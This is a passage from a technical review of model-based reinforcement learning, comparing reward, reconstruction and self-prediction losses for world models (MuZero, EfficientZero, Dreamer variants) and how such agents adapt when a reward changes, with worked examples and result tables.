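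The theorem shows only that a suitable model exists, not that training will find it. It also covers only one step and one value function. The state with value 7 might not correspond to anything in the environment, and the model's predictions from it could have little to do with what follows A or C.

A self-prediction loss can also conflict with the value loss, because it pulls the prediction towards the average encoding of the next state. Suppose two equally likely next states have encodings −1 and 1, and the value of an encoding z is z². The average value is 1, but the average encoding is 0, which has a value of 0. The two losses are sure to agree only if the value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant.

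The experiments partly support the theory. The 2025 paper first tested the losses on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 50 states each, using models too simple to represent the environment fully. The corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was almost deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random.

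The second set of tests used seven hard control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved agents that trained both the model and the value function with the MuZero-style loss. It made less difference when the loss trained only the model, and also on the dog tasks, where stochastic models beat deterministic ones even though the simulator is deterministic. This may be because some randomness makes it harder for the learning policy to exploit the model's mistakes. The correction made some models more random, as intended, but did not noticeably improve their value-aware error. The paper conjectures that fixing the value function mattered more than fixing the model.

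Voelcker and colleagues had earlier added random noise to the actions of a running humanoid. With strong noise, MuZero's loss did no better than self-prediction alone, while a value-aware loss that trained the value function separately performed better. They attributed this to the bias in MuZero's value learning. But their agents appear to have used deterministic models, which are calibrated even in random environments according to the 2025 analysis, so the variance term may not fully explain the result.

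### Where learning from costs provably works

For one classic family of problems, there is a proof that a MuZero-style method finds a nearly optimal controller. In linear quadratic Gaussian control, the state x changes linearly with the control u, the agent receives noisy observations y, and it tries to keep a quadratic cost c low:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise

yₜ = Cxₜ + noise

cₜ = xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

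Engineers who know these matrices can calculate the best controller exactly. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that an agent can learn a nearly optimal controller in fixed-length tasks without knowing the dynamics or predicting observations. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the result in a second part to tasks that continue indefinitely and to a method that, like MuZero, learns its dynamics only by predicting future costs.

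Predicting one cost at a time may not be enough. For example, if a cart's cost is the square of its position p, the current cost contains no information about its velocity w. But if the cart moves by w in the next step, the two costs add up to p² + (p + w)², which is zero only if both p and w are zero. Tian and colleagues therefore train on costs summed over several steps, which they see as a formal counterpart to the value predictions that work well in MuZero.

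The 2026 method starts with a long run of random controls. It fits the summed cost as a quadratic function of recent observations and controls, then factors the result to get a linear map from that history to a latent state. A second fit predicts the summed cost one step later, which yields the latent dynamics. Finally, the method calculates the best controller for the learned model.

Between the second fit and the last step, the method has to correct a problem much like the drift that de Vries and colleagues observed. In suitable coordinates, the summed cost is the squared length of the latent state, plus noise and a constant. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the two fits can end up in coordinates that are rotated relative to each other. The predicted next state then has the right cost but doesn't match the encoding of the next observation. Tian and colleagues add a regression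 that aligns the two. They suggest that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, but the MountainCar agents trained on three-step rollouts and drifted anyway. A nonlinear network can learn to read values correctly from both encoded and predicted states, even when they lie in different regions, so aligning them is less necessary.

With high probability, the learned controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of time steps in the data. Standard methods that predict observations improve at the same rate in T but depend less on the size of the system. A cost is a single number, while an observation may contain many. In one part of the proof, doubling the number of values in the history window multiplies the data required by at least 256.

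The guarantee also requires conditions that MuZero's usual tasks don't meet. The system must be linear and stable, and the data must come from random controls, so that they aren't concentrated on the behavior of one policy. Every part of the state must also eventually affect the cost. In the room with the key, the door and the ball, the ball never affects the reward, so the theorem wouldn't cover even a linear version of that room.

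## Should a model predict observations, rewards or its own future states?

MuZero's predicted latent states can drift away from its encodings of real observations because no term in its loss compares the two. Many later agents add a term that compares the latent state with either the observation itself, as in Dreamer, or the network's own encoding of a later observation.

### Three losses for one latent state

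Let z = e(o) be the latent state that an encoder e computes from observation o. After action a, the agent receives a reward r and a new observation o′. In simple squared-error form, the three training signals are

reconstruction = ‖d(z) − o‖²

reward and value = (r̂(z, a) − r)² + (v̂(z) − G)²

self-prediction = ‖g(z, a) − e(o′)‖²

Here d is a decoder that turns latent states back into observations, g is the dynamics function, r̂ and v̂ are the predicted reward and value, and G is the target return. MuZero and Dreamer use more elaborate versions and combine them with other terms.

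A model trained to reconstruct images keeps whatever covers many pixels, whether or not it matters to the agent. In a 64 × 64 image, a key that the agent needs might cover only four pixels. If the decoder leaves out the key and the squared error is 1 on each of those pixels, the loss rises by 4. Lowering the squared error by 0.001 on each of the other 4,092 pixels reduces the loss by slightly more than that. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss by reconstructing the background more accurately and leaving out the key.

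Predicting rewards and values trains the network to represent what affects the return and does not train it to represent anything else, but it provides little information to learn from. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this hurts MuZero when experience is scarce. A reward is a single number and is often zero, value targets are noisy because they depend on the network's own estimates, and policy targets come from a search that relies on the model still being trained.

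Self-prediction supplies a target with hundreds of numbers at every step, even when the reward is zero. It also favours dropping details that the model cannot predict, such as the position of the randomly rolling ball. However, the loss is exactly zero if the encoder gives every observation the same latent state, a failure called collapse.

### What prevents collapse

A small example shows both the problem and the most common remedy. Suppose the latent state is one number and training can change only its scale w. The current state is wu and the next is wu′, where u and u′ are fixed features of the two observations. If the model predicts the next state by multiplying the current one by p, the average loss is

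w² × average of (pu − u′)²

Unless the predictions are perfect, shrinking w always reduces this loss. Now apply a stop-gradient to the target, so that the update treats wu′ as a fixed number. The gradient for w becomes

2pw × average of u(pu − u′)

If p is the best possible multiplier, the average of u times the prediction error is zero. The gradient is then zero too, so the size of w does not change.

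*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version for linear models with any number of features. If the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder and no gradient flows through the target, the features can rotate during training but cannot shrink or merge. In tests on small random environments, two initially perpendicular features began to align when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Real agents only approximate an optimal predictor, for example by using one small enough to learn faster than the encoder.

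Another way to hold the target still is to use a target network, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow moving average of the original's. According to *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers who developed these methods for images disagreed about whether the target network or the stop-gradient was essential. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the linear proof to cover both methods, as well as models that depend on actions and agents that see only part of the environment.

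Their experiments, which measured how many independent directions the latent states used, favour the slow copy. On simulated robots, the latent states used all 50 directions at first, but when gradients flowed through the target, they lost many of them and returns fell. A plain stop-gradient and the slow copy each reduced this loss of directions. On 20 tasks from MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes Door Key, only the slow copy preserved the number of directions. A plain stop-gradient preserved fewer, but still more than using neither remedy.

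Redundancy reduction changes the loss itself. The program standardises two sets of features across a batch of examples and computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ between feature i in one set and feature j in the other. The loss, known as Barlow Twins, is

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum pushes matching features to correlate. A feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so a constant encoding now has a high loss. The second sum penalises features that duplicate each other, which rules out a partial collapse in which every feature carries the same information.

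### What self-prediction keeps

Preventing collapse leaves open which features the model keeps. Tang and colleagues worked this out for an idealised case with a fixed policy, a uniform distribution over starting states and transitions that are equally likely in both directions. In that case, training tends to increase the sum of λ² over the features, where λ is a feature's eigenvalue under the transition matrix. Roughly, λ measures how much of a feature's variation carries over to the next step.

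If the ball is equally likely to land in any of twenty cells at each step, its current position contains no information about the next one. Every feature of its position then has λ = 0, and encoding one adds nothing to the sum. But a lamp in the room that switches between on and off with probability 0.1 per step has λ = 0.8 and contributes 0.64, even though it never affects the reward. Self-prediction therefore filters out noise, but it may keep an irrelevant process that is easy to predict. The theorem also does not guarantee that training finds the best set of features. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which training gets stuck at a worse set.

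Ni and colleagues relate self-prediction to the other two signals by asking what each type of latent state must contain:

- A value-sufficient state determines the best achievable return after each action.
- A self-predictive state determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next latent state.
- An observation-predictive state determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next observation, and the agent can update it from each new observation.

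Ni and colleagues prove that every observation-predictive state is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive state is also value-sufficient, but the reverse doesn't hold. A self-predictive state can omit the ball, and a value-sufficient state can merge two situations with equal values that lead to different places. This result is consistent with Kim's point that a state may predict observations well and still be inadequate for control, because Ni and colleagues require an observation-predictive state to predict rewards too.

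A second theorem shows that self-prediction and value together make a separate reward predictor unnecessary in principle. If Q(z, a) is the best achievable return after action a, the reward follows from

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ × expected value of maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′)

In the key example, picking up the key has Q = 0.387 and leads to a state with value 0.430, so the reward is 0.387 − 0.9 × 0.430 = 0. The final step has Q = 1 and nothing follows it, so its reward is 1.

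These conditions set only a minimum. An encoder that copies the whole observation satisfies all three when the observation contains the full state. The theory also assumes exact predictions, but when outcomes are random, the usual squared-error loss trains the model to predict only the average next latent state.

### EfficientZero's consistency loss

Ye and colleagues added self-prediction to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero. Its dynamics function predicts a latent state ŝ, and the encoder computes s from the observation that actually followed. Both pass through a small network P₁, and the prediction also passes through a second one, P₂. The consistency loss is the negative cosine similarity of the results:

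consistency loss = −cos( sg(P₁(s)), P₂(P₁(ŝ)) )

As before, sg stops the gradient. The program applies this loss at each of five predicted steps and gives it a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the reward and policy losses and 0.25 for the value loss.

EfficientZero made two other changes. It predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately, and it corrects value targets that come from outdated policies. Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on 26 Atari games with one change removed at a time, using about two hours of play per game. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is human play.

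| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without summed rewards | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without corrected value targets | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

Removing the consistency loss hurt performance the most, lowering scores in 21 of the 26 games. In Pong, the agent went from winning by about 20 points to losing by 1.5. Frequent rewards did not prevent a drop in Qbert, where the score fell from about 13,800 to 5,300.

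EfficientZero also randomly shifts and brightens its training images (data augmentation). On eight games, removing augmentation left scores similar overall, while removing the consistency loss made them much lower, so most of the benefit comes from the loss.

Ye and colleagues trained a decoder on the frozen networks to see what the consistency loss changed. The decoder could rebuild the current screen from the latent state whether or not the network had trained with the loss. It could rebuild the basic picture from predicted states only if the network had trained with the loss. Without the loss, the predicted states drifted, as de Vries and colleagues also saw on MountainCar. An extra loss against this drift had mixed effects in de Vries and colleagues' small environments but helped a lot on Atari, which Ye and colleagues attribute to image observations and limited data.

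### Self-supervised losses and generalisation

Performance on familiar games doesn't reveal whether a richer signal also helps in new situations. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their own levels. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game and tested it on levels it had never seen. They then added three losses in turn, all of them self-supervised, which means that their targets come from the observations and need no reward:

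| Agent | Normalised score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning with a learned model, no search | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

A contrastive loss trains the network to distinguish a frame that could follow the current one from unrelated frames. Including the unrelated frames also prevents collapse, because a network that gives every frame the same latent state cannot tell them apart.

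Reconstruction helped least, even though Anand and colleagues had adjusted it to penalise the worst pixel in each image as well as the average error. It still made the model more accurate. In the game Chaser, when MuZero had trained with reconstruction, a decoder could locate the character several predicted steps ahead. Without reconstruction, the latent state held the character's exact position only for the current step. That position matters for reward, so plain MuZero was losing relevant information as well as irrelevant detail. Under value-equivalence theory, a model can ignore whatever has no effect on values, but it may struggle to learn everything that does from rewards and values alone.

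The benefit of self-supervision depended on varied training data. It barely helped with only 10 training levels, but with 100 or more it improved final scores and sped up learning.

Anand and colleagues also tested new reward functions in Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at unseen tasks without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. After training on 10 tasks, it succeeded in 26.5% without reconstruction and 25.0% with it. After fine-tuning on the new tasks, final success was slightly higher with reconstruction, but Anand and colleagues found no advantage across the whole fine-tuning period.

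They suggest several reasons. The training data came from policies pursuing the old tasks, and errors in reward and value may have biased the latent state towards features that mattered for those tasks. The agent also had to discover the new reward, which a better model of the environment doesn't solve by itself. The experiment does not separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that self-supervised features transfer poorly.

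### Dreamer without reconstruction

Researchers have also arrived at self-prediction by removing the decoder from Dreamer. Dreamer's dynamics loss is already a form of self-prediction, but it isn't enough on its own, as *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) found in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft.

Their agent, Dreamer-CDP, predicts the next observation's embedding instead of reconstructing the observation. This embedding is the continuous output of the image encoder, before Dreamer turns it into discrete codes. The loss is again a negative cosine similarity with a stopped gradient. Hauri and Zenke give the predictor a higher learning rate, as Tang and colleagues' theory recommends, instead of using a slow copy of the encoder.

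| Agent | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| – without embedding prediction | 3.2% | – |
| – without Dreamer's dynamics and representation losses | 6.3% | – |
| – without gradients from reward prediction | 12.7% | – |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% | – |

The difference in score between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 is within the margin of error, but Dreamer-CDP collected less reward. Results on the two measures can differ because the Crafter score gives more weight to variety. Reaching a new achievement in 1% of episodes raises the score more than improving an old one from 90% to 100%. Changing which memories DreamerV3 replays had already produced a higher score, 19.4%, so the training signal isn't the only limit on performance in Crafter.

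MuDreamer and DreamerPro are earlier agents that do not reconstruct observations. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) combines Dreamer with MuZero's approach by training the latent state to predict rewards, values and the action that led to each observation. It prevents collapse with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature according to its variation across a batch. MuDreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on Atari with limited data. It did worse in Crafter, and Hauri and Zenke suspect this is because actions there reveal less about what has changed. DreamerPro trains the network to assign two randomly shifted copies of an image to the same cluster.

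*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar et al., 2026) replaced reconstruction in DreamerV3 with the Barlow Twins loss and kept the rest of the method. This loss compares the image embedding with a linear function of the latent state at the same step, so the latent state has to preserve the embedding instead of the pixels. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, and on 50 Meta-World tasks, R2-Dreamer's learning curves were about level with those of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Training on one control task took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the same team's version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the original code.

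R2-Dreamer did clearly better on five tasks that Morihira and colleagues made visually difficult by shrinking the important objects. They reduced a ball to a twelfth of its size, for example, and a pole to a twentieth of its width. The key example describes the same situation, where drawing four pixels correctly barely reduces the reconstruction error. Data augmentation made R2-Dreamer worse on these tasks, probably because shifting the image can hide or distort small objects. DreamerPro, by contrast, failed on the standard control tasks without augmentation.

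*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which uses the Barlow Twins loss to predict the next embedding instead of matching the current one. A transformer predicts this embedding from the history of latent states and actions. The paper compares NE-Dreamer with DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro, using 12 million parameters for every agent. On four navigation and memory tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments, NE-Dreamer's learning curves were well above the others at 50 million steps. On the Control Suite, it roughly matched them.

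When Bredis and colleagues kept the transformer but trained it to match the current embedding instead of the next one, nearly all of the gain disappeared. Removing the transformer also caused a large drop in performance. Decoded images suggest that the gain comes from keeping important objects in the latent state. In DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer, an important object could appear at one step and fade at the next even though the scene hadn't changed, while NE-Dreamer retained it. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether their method would work as well where fine visual detail matters.

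### Tests with distractions

A moving background should hurt models that learn by reconstruction, because it fills most of the image and changes all the time. *StarWM* (2026) measured the effect on DreamerV3 with probes, small classifiers that predict an object's properties from the latent state. Against a plain background, a probe identified the object's shape 99.9% of the time. With random videos in the background, accuracy fell to 69.4%, and to 29.0% after 15 imagined steps. Burchi and Timofte put real-world videos behind the bodies in the Control Suite and found MuDreamer more robust than DreamerV3 and earlier agents without reconstruction. Morihira and colleagues left this test of R2-Dreamer to future work.

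In a more controlled comparison, Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots and changed only the auxiliary loss between agents. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than agents that predicted their own latent states. Agents trained on value alone did worst of all. Their loss allowed them to ignore the noise, but that doesn't mean they learned which inputs to ignore. With 128 random numbers, every method did badly on the four-legged "ant" robot.

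Random numbers are the easiest distraction for self-prediction to ignore because they have no pattern. A video background is partly predictable, so self-prediction may keep some of it. Bisimulation is stricter because it separates states only when their rewards or their transitions between groups of equivalent states differ. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a bisimulation objective. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to models that predict image features. On a block-pushing task with 1,000 training samples, five kinds of visual change reduced the JEPA-Bisim planner's success by 7.8% on average, compared with 47.6% for a similar planner without the encoder.

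### Choosing a signal

Predicting rewards and values may be enough when rewards are frequent and experience is plentiful, as MuZero's original Atari results suggest. EfficientZero's results suggest that adding self-prediction helps when experience is scarce, even in games with dense rewards.

For sparse rewards, Ni and colleagues recommend predicting observations. This worked best on the MiniGrid tasks, which give a reward only for success, followed by self-prediction and then value alone. The observations there are small, clean and deterministic, so predicting them wastes little. NE-Dreamer's success in DeepMind Lab seems to conflict with this, but its rival DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image, while Ni and colleagues' agents predicted the next observation. Both results are consistent with the idea that predicting the future matters more than whether the target is pixels or features.

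Evidence suggests that pixel reconstruction works poorly when backgrounds are distracting or objects are very small. Self-prediction handles noise well, but bisimulation may be better when the distraction is predictable.

An agent that will face many tasks needs a latent state that doesn't depend too heavily on one reward. Predicting rewards and values makes the latent state depend most strongly on both the reward and the current policy. Reconstruction and self-prediction need no reward, but they still depend on the policy that collects the data. Tang and colleagues' eigenvalues, for instance, are those of the transitions under one policy. EfficientZero and Dreamer fall in between because they also train the latent state on reward.

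In Crafter, blocking the gradients from reward prediction lowered Dreamer-CDP's score only from 16.2% to 12.7%, so most of what its latent state needed could be learned without them. But the agent still collected its data in pursuit of that reward, so the result doesn't show that the same latent state would work for a different reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) removes this influence too. It compares reconstruction with the R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer losses in agents whose task reward changes neither the world model nor the policy that explores.

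## Can the reward be changed without relearning everything else?

Moving the goal to another square doesn't change how keys and doors work. An agent with a separate world model should therefore be able to keep its learned dynamics p̂, replace the old reward with a new one, r′, and plan again:

v(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s, a) [ r′(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Repeating this update in every state gives the new values without further experience. This works only if p̂ is accurate in the states the new best policy visits. A model trained to match the old values may not be accurate there, as the example with states A, B and C showed.

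Rats seem to do something similar. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) describes experiments, reviewed by the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which rats explored a maze with no food. Once food appeared, they quickly performed almost as well as rats that had found food there from the start.

### The local change test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this ability into a test called local change adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two exits at opposite ends. At first, one pays 4 and the other pays 2. After the agent has learned this, the experimenters cut the first exit's reward to 1 without telling the agent. They also start every training episode in a small zone around that exit, which the agent can't leave except through the exit itself. The agent therefore sees the new reward but gets no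 new data from anywhere else.

Suppose the discount is 0.97 and the agent stands five steps from the first exit and ten from the second:

| | Value of going to the first exit | Value of going to the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 × 0.97⁴ = 3.54 | 2 × 0.97⁹ = 1.52 |
| After the change | 1 × 0.97⁴ = 0.89 | 1.52 |

The agent should now turn around, although nothing near it has changed. Before the change, the first exit was better unless it was at least 23 steps farther away than the second. Afterwards, the same is true with the exits swapped. In van Seijen and colleagues' 25-by-4 grid, the best policy therefore changes almost everywhere outside the zone.

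In the original version of the test, the experimenters then let the agent train in the whole environment again and measured how long it took to switch exits:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of episodes in the i-th evaluation that reach the second exit in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. A regret of zero means the agent switched before it got any new data from outside the zone. An agent that stored its model in a table and planned over every state had zero regret, even when it learned the model at a tenth of the usual rate. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 14,900 steps.

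*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if its average return is close to the best possible before the reward changes, and again afterwards, while it is still training only inside the zone.

### Three nearly identical planners

Wan and colleagues first tried three agents that stored their models and values in tables. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted:

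| What the model predicts | Which state's value the agent updates at each step | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

The agent that updated only its current state had a correct model. It learned that the first exit now gave a reward of 1, and its model still contained the route to the second. But after the change it was always inside the zone, so it never recalculated the values of states outside, and they remained out of date. Wan and colleagues count this as the first of four failure modes.

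The two-step agent updated values everywhere, but its model had the old policy built into it, which is the second failure mode. The model received only the current state and the next action, so it predicted the result of that action followed by whatever action the agent usually took after it. Suppose the first exit is to the right and the second is to the left. By the end of the original task, the agent nearly always moved right, so the model predicts that a step left will be followed by a step right, which returns the agent to where it started. In this model, almost no choice brings the agent closer to the second exit. The agent would need new data from outside the zone to correct the model.

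After the change, Sarsa(λ) kept walking to the first exit and collecting a reward of 1. The two failed agents did worse, mostly moving back and forth and collecting nothing. A partial update can therefore leave an agent with less reward than no update would.

Van Seijen and colleagues had already found a trade-off in predicting several steps at once. Replacing a one-step model with a five-step model lowered regret from about 43,000 steps to 34,500 when the task was learned from scratch, but raised it from about 1,700 to 34,800 after a local change.

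### MuZero adapts only in part

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of MountainCar with a second exit, so the car could finish either by reaching the top of the hill or by coming nearly to rest in the valley. With its best settings, MuZero had a regret of about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero had learned something it could reuse, but its regret was still well above zero on a very simple task.

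Running 100 simulations per move instead of 50 made little difference, so too little search was probably not the main problem. The amount of random exploration in the search mattered more. Halving it from the best setting raised the regret to about 5,900, and at three times the best setting or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy.

The two teams suggest different causes, but neither isolated the cause. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that parts of MuZero depend on the old policy, as the two-step model does. Wan and colleagues point to outdated values, because the value targets that MuZero has stored from its searches stay the same for states outside the zone after the reward changes.

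MuZero Reanalyze would refresh these targets by repeating the searches, but it would not correct the rewards of 4 recorded in old episodes. Another possible cause, suggested by the results of He et al., is that MuZero's model was never accurate about the route to the less attractive exit.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2: outdated data or forgetting

Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet on a task where the agent sees only images and must move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to one of two targets and hold it there. Neither agent adapted to the changed reward. PlaNet plans at decision time by sampling action sequences and adding up their predicted rewards. It has no value function, so outdated values can't explain its failure.

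The problem was in the models and the data that trained them. Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If the buffer keeps everything, old rewards interfere with new ones, which is the third failure mode. A reward predictor trained on squared error learns the average of the rewards in its data. If a fraction q of the stored visits to the first target still has the old reward, the predicted reward there is

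4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

This stays above the second target's reward of 2 until q falls below one third. In a later experiment with DreamerV2, the prediction was about 2.5 instead of 1, so the agent still had reason to prefer the first target. When Wan and colleagues let DreamerV2 train in the whole environment again, it didn't switch to the second target, even after much longer training.

Clearing the buffer caused the fourth failure mode, catastrophic forgetting. Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The model then learned the correct reward at the first target, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Training a neural network on one region changes weights that it also uses for other regions.

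A simpler kind of model avoided both problems. Wan and colleagues modified a linear version of Dyna whose inputs were sparse features, so learning about one state affected the predictions for only a few others. It learned its model from each new step as it arrived, without replaying old rewards. It planned using a large store of previously visited states, which do not become outdated when the reward changes. This agent adapted well on MountainCar, even when random actions replaced half of its own, but a version with neural networks failed.

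### Forgetting only what has changed

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to remove outdated data without losing the rest. When a new sample arrives and the buffer already holds enough samples from nearby states, the program deletes the oldest of those samples. New data from the zone therefore replace the old data collected there, while data about the second exit remain.

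The program has to learn which states are close to each other. It trains a network on early random exploration to give similar encodings to states one action apart, then keeps that network fixed.

With this buffer, a neural version of Dyna adapted on MountainCar and a small grid, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted on the arm task. On MountainCar, the buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the ordinary buffer. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 at the first target, and its predictions elsewhere stayed accurate enough. With a small ordinary buffer, it also predicted 1 at the first target but lost its prediction of the reward at the second.

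PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting individual steps would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead erased only the outdated rewards and continued to train the dynamics on the rest of each sequence. Better data was enough for both agents to adapt, so their planning methods were adequate for this task. Those methods may not be adequate for harder tasks. In this one, the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, random exploration covered the environment well, and only the reward changed.

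*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) splits the reward predictor into parts for different regions of the environment. When the agent meets an unexpected reward, it discards the old data for that region, freezes the encoder and dynamics, and retrains only that region's reward predictor. This agent adapted much faster than one with local forgetting, even when rewards were noisy. But it divides the environment into regions by reward, which suits a test with two rewarded areas and zero reward everywhere else. Other environments may be harder to divide this way.

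### What about DreamerV3?

There appear to be no published results on this test for DreamerV3 or any later agent. Meinert and colleagues' October 2026 review cites only the results for PlaNet and DreamerV2. Alver and colleagues cite the DreamerV3 paper but took their Dreamer baselines from the 2023 study, which used DreamerV2.

The closest evidence comes from changes to the dynamics. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, changed the motors of a simulated two-legged walker while DreamerV3 was training. They compared different rules for which data to keep, and measured the average return over the 90,000 frames after the change:

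| Change | Keep all data | Keep the latest 10,000 steps | Keep a more diverse sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

DreamerV3 is therefore still vulnerable to outdated data. Discarding old data helped after a large permanent change, but it hurt when the old conditions returned or had never changed. Meinert and colleagues also cite a study in which DreamerV3 largely forgot earlier Atari games after learning new ones.

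Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compared discarding the old data with resetting the learned dynamics. After gravity doubled, the agent that discarded its data but kept its model averaged 323 over the first 30,000 frames, while the agent that reset its dynamics averaged 171. Later they performed about equally, at 459 and 441. An agent that kept both the data and the model reached only 256. The old model was thus a useful starting point even though its predictions were wrong. However, these walkers could gather new data freely, so neither study shows how DreamerV3 would do if it saw a change in only one place.

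Outside the local change test, an agent may never notice a change. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, tested DreamerV2 in small grid worlds. The agent adapted when a different key opened the door and when harmless lava became harmful. But when harmful lava became safe and opened a shortcut, it never found the new route. Two of Sutton's three Dyna agents had also missed a new shortcut.

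### Exploring before there is a reward

Agents do much better when they explore without a task first. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, which builds on the first version of Dreamer. While exploring, it receives no task reward and instead looks for situations that its model can't yet predict. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image, and the agent's temporary reward is their disagreement:

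D(s, a) = (1/4) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

Here μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average of all five. Disagreement is better than prediction error for an agent in a room with a randomly rolling ball. The ball's next position remains unpredictable, so prediction error would keep drawing the agent to the ball. But with enough data, all five networks learn to predict the same average position, and their disagreement disappears. The agent also trains its exploration policy inside the world model, so it can head for unvisited places where it expects disagreement.

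After Plan2Explore finishes exploring, the experimenters give it a reward function. It uses the function to label its stored experience, trains a new reward predictor on the labels, and trains a new actor and critic inside the existing world model. Without any further interaction with the environment, it nearly matched Dreamer across 20 control tasks with image inputs, although Dreamer had received the task reward throughout. In another experiment, it explored for 1,000 episodes and then needed only a few episodes with the reward to become competitive.

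This is good evidence that dynamics learned without a reward can support later tasks. However, the procedure avoids most of the difficulties of the local change test. The new reward labels cover all the stored data, so no old rewards remain. The actor and critic are new, so they have no outdated behavior or value estimates. The exploration data also cover much more of the environment than data collected by an agent pursuing one goal.

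Successor features offer another way to reuse what an agent has learned. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, with weights w. For each policy π, the agent learns ψ, the expected discounted sum of those features. The policy's value under any such reward is then

v_π(s) = ψ_π(s) · w

In the example with two exits, suppose the features record which exit the agent takes. From the same starting point, the policy that goes to the first exit has ψ = (0.89, 0), and the policy that goes to the second has ψ = (0, 0.76). When w changes from (4, 2) to (1, 2), the first policy's value falls from 3.54 to 0.89, while the second's stays at 1.52. Although ψ depends on the old policies, the agent can switch to the second exit at once because it has stored both policies. But it must already have learned a policy that goes to the second exit, and the features must be able to express the new reward.

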